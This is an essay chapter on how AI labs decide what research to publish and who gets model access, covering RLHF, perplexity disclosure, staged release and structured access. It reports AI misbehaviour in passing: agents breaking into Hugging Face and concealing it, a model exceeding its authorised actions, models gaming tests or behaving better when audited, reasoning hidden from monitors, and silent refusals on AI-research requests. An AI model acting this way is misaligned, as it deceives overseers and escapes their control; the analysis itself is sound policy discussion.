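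In June 2017, the same month as the transformer paper, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train an AI system on human judgments. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing people about 900 pairs of short clips and asking which clip in each pair looked more like a backflip. The purpose was safety, since nobody could write a precise rule for a good backflip, and the same would be true of most things people want from AI. In 2022 OpenAI used the method on GPT-3. People preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Later that year OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which it had trained in a similar way.

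Anthropic argues that RLHF counts as safety research because later methods, including Constitutional AI, depended on it and because it makes models more useful for studying safety. It also hopes that developers will invest more in safety once they see that safety makes their models more valuable. That may happen, but a method that increases AI sales also brings in money to build stronger models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use RLHF as their example of a secret worth stealing, writing that someone who obtained it early could have improved every language model they trained afterward.

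Inventing RLHF and publishing it were separate decisions, though the debate often treats them as one. OpenAI helped to invent RLHF, so it could have built ChatGPT even if nobody had published the 2017 paper. Publication mainly helped other companies to follow. If ChatGPT started a dangerous race, that is an argument against developing RLHF or releasing ChatGPT, but only a weak one against publishing the paper.

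#### Interpretability

Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, raises the same problem. In 2022 Anthropic's researchers published a study of "induction heads", parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it will come next. Later that year academics used a test based on that behaviour to design H3, an alternative to the transformer intended to process long texts with less computation. Anthropic classified the first paper as safety research, but it still gave others a target for building more efficient models.

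Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan considered such cases in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023). They found no general answer and argued that the decision depends on how much the work helps safety compared with how much it could advance capabilities. They recommended publishing work widely if it has little potential to advance capabilities, and otherwise showing it first to a few trusted people and organisations.

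This is better than deciding by category, because it judges a paper by its effects rather than its purpose. It also requires a reviewer to compare two uncertain quantities. The reviewer can use the table of months and days to help estimate one of them, the time rivals gain. If an interpretability paper also shows how to make training 10% more efficient, rivals gain about two weeks at most. Helping many safety researchers is easily worth that. If a paper doubles efficiency and improves safety only slightly, the lab has a reason to withhold it, however the paper is labelled.

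A lab can often withhold one part of a paper, such as a trick that made the training run cheaper, and publish the rest, as it can with a paper that could be misused. RLHF couldn't be split this way, because the same technique made models follow instructions and made them worth buying.

### When safety papers become training data

Safety research can also do harm through training data. Papers and forum posts about AI systems that lie, cheat or resist control end up in that data, as published test questions do. A model trained on enough of this text might come to treat such behaviour as normal for an AI. If so, publishing warnings about the behaviour could make it slightly more likely.

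There is experimental evidence that documents about how AI behaves affect the behaviour of models trained on them. Early in 2025, a team that included Anthropic researchers trained models on invented documents claiming that Claude often games its tests, and the models became more inclined to do so. In January 2026 Cameron Tice and colleagues published *Alignment Pretraining*, a controlled study in which they trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on different mixtures of text. Adding documents about badly behaved AI made the models behave worse, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of misaligned answers in their tests from 45% to 9%. The later training that turns a raw model into an assistant weakened these effects but did not remove them.

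Because the researchers chose the training mixture themselves, this is much stronger evidence about cause than the lag of open models. Its implications for any one paper are less clear. The team added large numbers of artificial documents, whereas a real paper is a tiny part of a model's training data and can be outweighed by decades of science fiction about murderous robots. The models were also small by current standards, and their answers to test questions may not predict how an AI agent behaves when carrying out tasks.

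The results give researchers a reason to be careful with bulk material, such as thousands of transcripts in which a model schemes against its users. They can put these files behind a login or mark them with canary strings, and still publish the findings openly. Developers can also filter such text out of their training data or add better examples, as the 2026 experiment did. But canary strings work only if developers look for them, and a lab that takes its training data from someone else's collection may never check.

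## What outsiders lose when capability research is withheld

Secrecy can give a lab a lead of a few months, but much of the harm falls on people outside the lab. University scientists, legislators and the public know little about the strongest AI systems beyond what their makers disclose. When a lab withholds capability research, it may keep them from learning how capable its systems are, how it built them, or what went wrong.

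Rivals mostly want methods, such as the recipe for training a model, while many of the complaints about secrecy concern failures and measurements, such as an unreleased model's benchmark scores. OpenAI disclosed a failure when it let investigators describe how its agents broke into Hugging Face, but it didn't publish how it had trained the agents. The categories overlap a little, since a list of failed training experiments would save a competitor months of trying the same things.

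### Academics and methods they have never seen

Independent scientists can't look for the dangers in a training method if they don't know what it is. With OpenAI's o1, academics could study the answers but not the hidden reasoning. DeepSeek's R1 showed its reasoning in full, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) examined it. The paper found that R1 was more likely to give harmful answers than DeepSeek's non-reasoning model, and that people could use R1 to write attacks on other models' safety training.

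Outsiders still can't examine much of today's training. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks with an automatic reward. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) summarises a warning from Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, that intensive training can amplify bad behaviour if even one reward has a loophole. Some recent alignment incidents involved faulty environments. Without access to the environments, outsiders can't study which loopholes do the most damage. Publishing ten broken environments would probably help outsiders a lot and rivals very little.

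Secrecy can also leave good ideas unused. Albergotti recalls that IBM conceived a simpler kind of processor, called RISC, in 1975 but set it aside because it served no business purpose. Researchers at Berkeley heard of it five years later and developed it with government money, and almost every smartphone now contains a RISC processor.

Universities can afford some useful experiments, although the labs could answer that academics need chips more than methods. Daniel Zhang told Albergotti that even Stanford's doctoral students lacked the computing power for their theses, and a method for building a frontier model is of little use to somebody who can't afford to train a small one. But Gundlach and colleagues learned a good deal about the transformer from models with at most 29 million parameters, which a university can afford to train.

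### Laws and plans for the wrong systems

Legislators write rules for systems they can't inspect. California and New York both use a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations to decide which models count as frontier models. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer operations than this, and often far fewer. Outside estimates had been much higher, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

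A regulator who relied on the threshold alone would have missed some of the most capable models on the market. Anthropic had been asking since June for a lower threshold of 10²⁵, so it wasn't defending the loophole. But legislators could have used this information about its products when they chose the number.

The public also had a less alarming picture of the pace of research than Anthropic did. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document. There it gave a central estimate just below a twofold speed-up and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one indicator in that version.

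METR examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though it considered that share very uncertain too. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who pointed out that the acceleration shows up only when unreleased models are included. Anyone who followed only the released products could therefore reasonably have concluded that the pace had not changed.

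A lab can argue that it can keep governments informed without publishing anything. It can brief officials in private, or let an evaluator see everything and publish the conclusions. METR's investigation shows that the second approach can work, because the public learned how fast Anthropic was progressing but not the methods it used.

However, readers can't check the conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to the opening note of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that what drove the speed-up was commercially sensitive and that revealing it risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go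 faster". That is a good reason to withhold a method, but a weaker reason to withhold a figure for how fast the company is going.

### Power in a few firms

Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument that secret AI development could concentrate power. Companies will first use their most advanced systems internally. A company can use such a system to speed up its own research, build a better system with the results, and repeat. Its lead could then grow for months without a product launch to alert outsiders. A small group of people might end up with economic or political power that no government had noticed in time to check. The same secrecy would hide a system that was misbehaving while it helped to build its successor.

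Apollo Research recommended that companies extend their safety policies to the AI systems they use internally, tell selected outsiders such as governments what those systems are and what they are used for, and make emergency plans with the authorities. Its report relies on scenarios and comparisons with other dangerous industries, so it shows that a concentration of power is possible but doesn't establish that it is likely.

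Some of its premises look stronger now. In November 2026, Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, while its best product scored 179.4. That 6.9-point gap is larger than the one between Anthropic's products Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. But Anthropic's staff told METR that research advanced mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous work.

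A small country or a trade union needs to know that a powerful internal system exists and what the company uses it for, which is why Apollo asked for disclosure of both. Publishing the methods for training a frontier model would help them very little, because those methods mostly benefit organisations that already own large data centres.

### Mistakes that need an outside critic

Other people have found expensive mistakes in published capability research. In 2020 Kaplan, then working with OpenAI, was the lead author of *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which advised developers to use most of their additional computing power on larger models and relatively little on more text. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper corrected this advice two years later. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed DeepMind's data from a graph and found that one of DeepMind's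 three estimates did not fit it. That estimate's error margins were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

If OpenAI had kept the 2020 paper secret, nobody at DeepMind could have corrected it. OpenAI might have found the error itself, because a lab that trains models of the wrong size wastes its own money. But a company has less incentive to find errors that make it look good or support its argument, such as overconfidence in a safety case.

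Outsiders can also use internal data to challenge popular beliefs about AI. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI at work to argue that the systems complete much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could do with 80% success grew far more slowly than two well-known forecasts implied. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic because it had not released figures of the same detail and quality.

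Naam and METR seem to disagree, possibly because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, where AI may improve faster than it does on messy work. This debate would be impossible without the companies' figures.

### Researchers who leave

Some scientists say that Google DeepMind's embargo and OpenAI's caution about economic research have driven people out. The public doesn't necessarily lose the work of those who leave. Tom Cunningham, the economist who left OpenAI in 2025, is now at METR and contributed to Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), an analysis of figures that OpenAI had published.

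Scientists who stay may find it harder to move to academia later, because a university can't judge years of secret work. Labs can fairly say that they pay well and that adults are free to accept such terms. There doesn't seem to be a reliable count of the scientists who have left over secrecy, only individual cases. More worryingly, the people who mind secrecy most may also be the most likely to object to a bad decision, so a lab that drives them away loses its internal critics.

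### Christiano's case for publishing measurements

Paul Christiano, lead author of the 2017 paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback and founder of the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, made a useful argument for treating the publication of measurements separately from the publication of methods. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), he argued that publishing what existing systems can and can't do substantially reduces risk, even if it also attracts investment in AI.

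Christiano favored publishing test tasks, the results of those tests, and descriptions of AI systems' strengths and weaknesses. People who understand these can anticipate dangers, and labs and governments are more likely to take precautions against a problem they have seen demonstrated. He didn't favor publishing every training secret, and would publish small improvements in how to build an AI agent only where they were hard to separate from the test results.

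Part of his case was that agents built from language models were an unusually safe route to powerful AI, because people can read the steps they write down. He also thought that if developers neglected agents, easy improvements would pile up until somebody invested heavily, and progress would then come all at once.

The obvious objection to publishing measurements is that impressive results attract money and show rivals what to copy, as o1 did when OpenAI announced that long reasoning worked. Christiano accepted that drawback and judged the benefit larger, but nobody has measured either. His claim about the safety of agents has held up poorly. OpenAI's agents tried to conceal their attack on Hugging Face, and the company expects monitoring models by reading their written reasoning to become harder. The argument for publishing measurements still holds, and is arguably stronger, since people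 need more warning about systems they can't easily supervise.

### What OpenAI disclosed

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Labs usually keep this measurement secret.

A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. It learns to do this in pretraining, the stage in which it processes an enormous amount of text. Perplexity measures how well it has learned. To calculate it, researchers take a text the model hasn't seen and record the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Suppose those probabilities were 50%, 25% and 50%. Then

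log-perplexity = −(ln 0.5 + ln 0.25 + ln 0.5) / 3 ≈ 0.92

perplexity = e^0.92 ≈ 2.5

On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between two and a half equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0. Log-perplexity is also called the "loss", and lower values are better.

OpenAI tests its models on a sample of its own code that it kept out of training. GPT-3.5's loss on this sample was about 0.99, GPT-4's was about 0.91, and recent models' losses are below 0.8. 凤凰网 gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model OpenAI had not released. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1 between GPT-3.5 and the unreleased model.

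Pachocki links these small differences to large changes in ability. GPT-3.5 could hold a conversation, and GPT-4 could reason productively step by step. According to The Free Press Journal, a model at about 0.76 began to answer long-standing mathematical questions one after another. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

#### Why OpenAI accepted the cost

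Pachocki wrote that the figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighs this. He expects AI to help find fundamental improvements in pretraining "as soon as 2027", and to do so faster than people improve their methods of supervising AI. Perplexity could serve as an early warning because a lab can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

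OpenAI probably lost little by publishing the curve. It revealed a result but not the method behind it, and the result was flattering, since its models had improved steeply in 2026. Still, the curve showed rivals that pretraining could be improved further. They might have thought it had little left to give, since, as Mowshowitz points out, OpenAI's pretraining had hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

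#### The proposal for common limits

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a sufficient advance is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. After meeting the condition, developers would set the next limit.

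PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that OpenAI's chief scientist did not propose a first limit or a date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* cites Reuters' reporting that he also did not specify exactly what the milestone would be, how to measure it or who would verify it.

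Those details are urgent if the trend continues. Cotra and Denain calculated that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, it would fall from 0.732 in November 2026 to Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 within two and a half to four months. At the older rate, it would take about a year and a half to reach 0.70. This is a rough projection from a few months of data, but it suggests that the labs have little time to negotiate.

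### Problems with the measure

Perplexity depends on the test text. Code is more predictable than a novel, so a lab that tests on code will get a lower figure than one that tests on novels. A shared test would make the figures comparable, but OpenAI can hardly publish its private code, and if it did, the code would soon end up in other labs' training data.

The score also depends on the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. If a model's total uncertainty about a file, the sum of all the logarithms, is 91,000, a tokenizer that cuts the file into 100,000 tokens gives a log-perplexity of 0.91. One that cuts it into 90,000 longer tokens gives 1.01. That difference is larger than the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for the new tokenizer it introduced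 with GPT-4o. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, though OpenAI concedes that its test set is small.

The loss can't reach zero because some text is impossible to predict, but nobody knows where its floor is. The step from 0.761 to 0.732 would remove about 18% of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.60, and almost half if it were 0.70. Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki's warning that progress will appear to slow near the floor, while smaller reductions in loss will bring larger improvements in ability.

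#### Gains after pretraining

The most serious problem is that perplexity doesn't measure what a model learns later. Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), using OpenAI's own models as evidence. The scores in the right-hand column come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
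|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same perplexity but differ by 22 points in capability, mostly because of reinforcement learning. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Pachocki acknowledged this weakness and proposed adding other measurements, so Kaplan's objection applies mainly to a limit based on perplexity alone.

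Kaplan also thinks labs could easily evade such a limit. A lab could make its loss look worse by changing the last part of pretraining, without weakening the finished product. Customers don't choose a model by its pretraining loss, so the lab would lose almost nothing. But to make a model look worse on a broad capability index, the lab would have to either sell an inferior product or lie.

His third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push labs towards smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers less safe. He cites an automated audit of four Claude models, in which the misalignment score fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest (lower is better). The sample is small, and the largest model was also the best at recognising tests, so it may have behaved better only during the audit. Kaplan acknowledges that the evidence is preliminary.

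Pachocki has the opposite worry, that a stronger base model can do more reasoning without writing it down, which would leave monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts that OpenAI's data show this happening but expects monitors to improve as well. Neither company has published enough for an outsider to judge which danger is greater.

Kaplan would keep perplexity as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Embedded evaluators would check the figures.

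### Which labs followed

Two other companies published comparable figures within two weeks. Microsoft AI tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set and reported 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開*. This suggests that labs can share a test when they want to. According to PYMNTS, Microsoft's AI chief nevertheless warned that labs' scores are not directly comparable, and Google DeepMind researchers pointed out that a low score doesn't prove accuracy.

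Anthropic published its own curve with Kaplan's essay. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, its best product, and 0.225 for its best internal model. These numbers are far lower than OpenAI's only because Anthropic uses different data and units. Outsiders can still compare the shapes of the two curves, and both became much steeper in 2026. Some commentators called on Google to publish its curve when Anthropic did.

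Outside reactions to OpenAI's essay were mostly warm, even from people who doubted the measure. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural basis for limits and hoped that other companies would publish theirs. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thanked the company for sharing more than Anthropic had. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score, which is a strong reason not to treat any particular score as safe.

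Anthropic may have earlier redacted the same perplexity scores it later published. Nathan Calvin, quoted by Mowshowitz, suspected that METR's unredacted report contained them, though he had no private information. If he was right, Anthropic removed the scores in early November because they might help competitors, then published them a month later, after OpenAI had published first. The risk can't have changed much in four weeks, but OpenAI's publication had made silence look bad. This suggests that labs may withhold some measurements out of habit.

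A lab can avoid that by deciding about each item separately.

| What a lab could disclose | Who gains most | What it gives rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Capability scores of unreleased models | Governments, forecasters, the public | The lab's position, and a target |
| Perplexity over time | Forecasters, labs negotiating a limit | Evidence of how much pretraining can still improve |
| Computing power used in training | Legislators who set thresholds | A hint of how efficient the secret methods are |
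| How much AI speeds up the lab's research | Governments, evaluators | A reason to automate more, but no instructions |
| What internal systems are used for | Governments, the lab's own staff | Some idea of its plans |
| Incidents and broken training environments | Safety researchers, other labs | Little, once the lab removes working attacks |
| Failed capability experiments | Academics | Time saved on dead ends |
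| The training recipe | Academics, start-ups | Usually days to months, occasionally more |
| Code and training data | Anyone trying to reproduce the result | The recipe, plus the engineering work |

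## Deciding who gets access to a new model

Deciding who can use a model is separate from deciding what to publish about it, and a lab can usually choose to give only some people access.

### From internal use to open weights

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes a range of access, from systems only their developer can use to systems whose weights, code and training data anyone can download. As access widens, outsiders can learn more about a model and the developer has less control over it.

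| Who has access | What outsiders can study | What the lab can monitor | Whether the lab can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own staff and AI agents | Only what the lab chooses to show | All use, at least in principle | Yes, except for harm already done |
| Selected testers or customers | Whatever the terms allow | Each tester's use, if the model stays on the lab's servers | Yes, unless testers received copies |
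| Anyone, through a website or app | Answers to ordinary prompts | Every prompt and answer | Yes |
| Developers, through an interface for their own programs (an API) | Answers in bulk, and sometimes the effects of further training | Every request, though not always who is behind it | Yes, but products built on the model stop working |
| Anyone, by downloading the weights | The model's inner workings, and its behaviour after changes | Almost nothing | No |
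| Anyone, with the training data and code as well | How the data shaped the model | Almost nothing | No |

Solaiman also counts staged release as a level of access, but it is a timetable for moving through the other levels, and a leak can cut it short. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own servers and planned to release the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days. Letting only approved people download a model is also unreliable, because they can pass the file on.

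*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes two limitations of keeping a model on the lab's servers. Monitoring doesn't always reveal misuse, because a criminal and a program's maintainer may send the same request when looking for flaws in the program. And when a company retires a model, other scientists can no longer repeat experiments that used it.

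If the lab chooses the early testers, they may worry about losing future access, as evaluators do. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose the testers instead, which would also stop the lab from filling the list with friendly customers.

### Structured access

Shevlane argues in *Structured Access* (2022) that AI labs should think less about which information to share and more about how people may use a system. A trained model is a file that people can copy, but it is also a tool, and a company can let people use it without giving them the file.

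Restricting access to a new model takes two kinds of control. Use controls limit who may use the model and for what. A developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose illnesses could leave medical texts out of the training data, or vet customers and turn away those who want diagnoses. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from removing those limits or building a copy without them. These are much easier to enforce when the model runs on the developer's servers, because a user who has the weights can retrain it.

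Shevlane uses DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot, as an example of what goes wrong without such controls. Its researchers worried about offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Withholding the code couldn't block only the offensive replies. Users who couldn't replace it had no working chatbot, while those who found a substitute online had the full chatbot, including its offensive replies.

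Structured access leaves the company in charge of who may use the technology and how. Shevlane responds that the company could hand those decisions to another body, or governments could regulate them. He also suggests letting academics test a model's inner workings remotely, so that they can still study it when access is limited. Both proposals depend on the company or a government carrying them out. Structured access also does not rule out distillation.

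### GPT-2, the first staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. It delayed the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media.

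The delay gave OpenAI time to study these dangers. It signed agreements giving four research institutions early access to the larger versions, and watched online forums for signs of misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported the results when the full model came out.

#### Credibility and detection

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, working at Cornell University with OpenAI, tested whether readers would believe GPT-2's news stories. They gave the model the opening of a real *New York Times* article, had it write 20 continuations and kept the three or four most readable. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger versions, the figure was around 75%, statistically similar to that for genuine articles.

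Choosing the best stories by hand makes a model look better than it is, so Kreps and McCain repeated the experiment with an automatic process. The largest version still did better than the 774-million-parameter version, but the gap was smaller than the one between the 774-million and 355-million versions. Many readers noticed mistakes in the stories but explained them away.

OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's text with about 95% accuracy in a test with equal numbers of human and machine texts. Its positive results would be less reliable where machine text is rare. Suppose GPT-2 wrote 100 of the 10,000 posts on a website, and the detector is wrong 5% of the time about both kinds. It would flag 95 machine-written posts and 495 human ones, so more than four-fifths of the flagged posts would be human. Short texts were harder to classify, and a simpler detector's accuracy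 dropped from about 84% to 76% after OpenAI retrained GPT-2 on Amazon reviews. OpenAI expected websites to keep relying on other clues, such as how many accounts share an internet address.

#### The charge of publicity-seeking

Critics accused OpenAI of using the danger to advertise the model. Romero (2026), in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, still can't say whether the delay was a marketing gimmick, though he leans towards thinking OpenAI was worried.

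OpenAI's report contains some evidence for both sides. The company did a good deal of dull work that a publicity stunt wouldn't need, including a template legal agreement for sharing unreleased systems. But it also found that most discussion of misusing GPT-2 on public forums came after the first announcement, and it attributed this to media coverage. Whatever OpenAI intended, announcing a dangerous model had created an attention hazard, though the discussion had declined by the middle of May.

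#### What the delay achieved

OpenAI saw very little misuse, but this doesn't show staged release worked. There was nothing to compare it with, and criminals may have had little use for a model whose output a person still had to check. OpenAI also admits in its report that it could watch public forums but not governments or sophisticated gangs.

The later stages of GPT-2's release probably protected less than the earlier ones. Once the 774-million version was public in August, anyone could produce stories nearly as convincing as the full model's. By then, students had also rebuilt GPT-2 or were about to. Connor Leahy, who later ran Conjecture, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers, while two students at Brown University published theirs. OpenAI concluded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy because it had already described the model,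 so motivated people could copy it.

Staged release gave researchers a chance to test the model's effects before everyone had it, and the tests on readers and detectors were useful. Staged release works best if a lab decides beforehand which findings would stop the next stage. OpenAI said that misuse would affect its timing, but did not say how much misuse would change it.

### Marginal risk

Almost any capable model can help somebody do harm, so a lab can't decide whether to release one from a list of possible harms alone. Kapoor and colleagues propose assessing marginal risk, the additional harm people could do with an openly released model beyond what they can already do with existing tools, including closed models and web search.

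Their method has six steps. One of their examples is fake sexual images of real people, made without consent.

1. **Name the threat.** Individuals and online groups make such images of people they know and of public figures.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** People already used Photoshop and face-swapping software for this, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
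3. **Describe the existing defences.** Social media platforms can remove the images, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates removals between them.
4. **Find out what open weights add.** People can retrain an open image generator on photographs of one person and share the result, so that others need no skill to use it. A company with a closed model can block such requests, but users of an open model can easily remove the safeguards.
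5. **Ask how easily society could defend itself.** Many of these models run on a telephone or a laptop, so nobody can recall them. Websites can still ban the versions made for this purpose, and governments can punish people who spread the images.
6. **State the uncertainties.** Better safeguards on future models won't affect copies already in circulation, and some images will spread on encrypted services.

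Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open image models add considerable risk here. They conclude the opposite about open models that find security flaws, because attackers had used automated tools to find flaws for years, defenders could use the new models too, and nobody had shown that criminals were succeeding with open models.

That second answer went out of date within about two years. It assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not upset the balance between attack and defence. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Releasing the weights of such a model would have made a tool far more capable than earlier ones available to any criminal while most of the flaws were still unfixed. A low estimate of marginal risk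 applies only to one model at one date, so the lab has to make a new estimate for each new model.

The method's inventors point out that it doesn't weigh risk against the benefits of release and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. They applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies may still be right, but they don't by themselves show that open models add risk.

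#### When small steps add up

A lab that compares each model with the best one already available may approve a long series of small increases in risk. Suppose ten releases in a row each make a type of fraud 10% cheaper than it was with the previous tool. No single release looks important, but together they cut the cost by 65% (1 − 0.9^10), a change no lab decided was acceptable. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next, so one lab's careless release makes the marginal risk of other labs' models look smaller.

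Supporters of the method can reply that the comparison is still correct for each decision. If nine of those models are already online, withholding the tenth prevents only the last 10%, and the tenth model's benefits may outweigh that. This is true of a single release, but because a lab makes many, it can report two figures, one against today's tools and one against the tools of a fixed date, such as January 2024. The lab can also set a limit on the second figure before it faces the pressure of a launch. No single lab can enforce a limit on what all labs release together, which is one reason to want a shared rule.

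### How labs restricted their models in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. According to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?*, about 50 partners got access, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase. Semafor's *Anthropic says Mythos model too powerful for release* (2026) reports that the partners were to strengthen their defences against hacking with AI. Giving defenders a head start in this way applies coordinated disclosure to a model.

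Limiting access also suited Anthropic in other ways. iPress.ua's *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*, summarising a Bloomberg article, notes that Mythos was expensive to run at a time when the company could barely meet demand for its existing products. The limits made it harder for Chinese companies to train their models on Mythos's answers. Since the public couldn't try Mythos, most early reports of its abilities came from Anthropic and its partners.

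According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Dario Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding Mythos back from February to June. If so, the delay is evidence of a safety motive, as is the delay of the first Claude in 2022. But a company that lacks the computers to serve more customers gives up less by delaying a release than it seems to.

#### One model under two names

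In June, Anthropic began selling one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with different safeguards for each. This is a fairly pure example of structured access, since the company can offer the same abilities to different customers on different terms.

The Digger's *Claude refuses to work on tools that might compete with it* describes how Fable worked at launch. If a user asked for something too dangerous in chemistry, biology or computer security, Fable notified the user and passed the request to an older, weaker model. Anthropic wrote in its system card that new safeguards would also "limit Claude's effectiveness" on requests for help building advanced language models, but Fable did not notify users when this happened.

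Anthropic argued that its silent limits on Fable avoided speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms, which already prohibited using Claude to build competing models. If users were notified of a limit, such a developer would also know when to try another wording. But silent limits make it harder for outsiders to test a model, which is one of the main benefits of a public service. An academic measuring how well Fable does AI research would have unknowingly published a result that was too low. A careful reader could have learned of the policy from the system card. A lab that wants outside testing could also switch off such limits for approved evaluators. The policy also protects Anthropic from competitors.

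#### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

OpenAI paused parts of its work on GPT-6 Astra in August because of the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said this might be the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model for that reason. OpenAI released Astra in September but limited its full cyber functions to a small group.

Later that month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

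These two dangers need different remedies. A lab can vet customers who might misuse a model, but vetting does little to stop the model itself from exceeding its instructions, which can happen even when the customer is honest.

#### What other labs release

Restricting access to a model works only until somebody else offers the same ability. Mistral, a French company, and Chinese labs such as Moonshot continued to release weights in 2026, and open models trail the best closed ones by only months. Competitors with closed models also kept releasing them. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

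This limits what a lab can achieve by holding back a model, but holding it back can still help. A few months is enough time to repair many security flaws, as long as the people who repair them get the model first. The delay does little to prevent a harm with no remedy, such as the fake images, unless the other labs also hold back.

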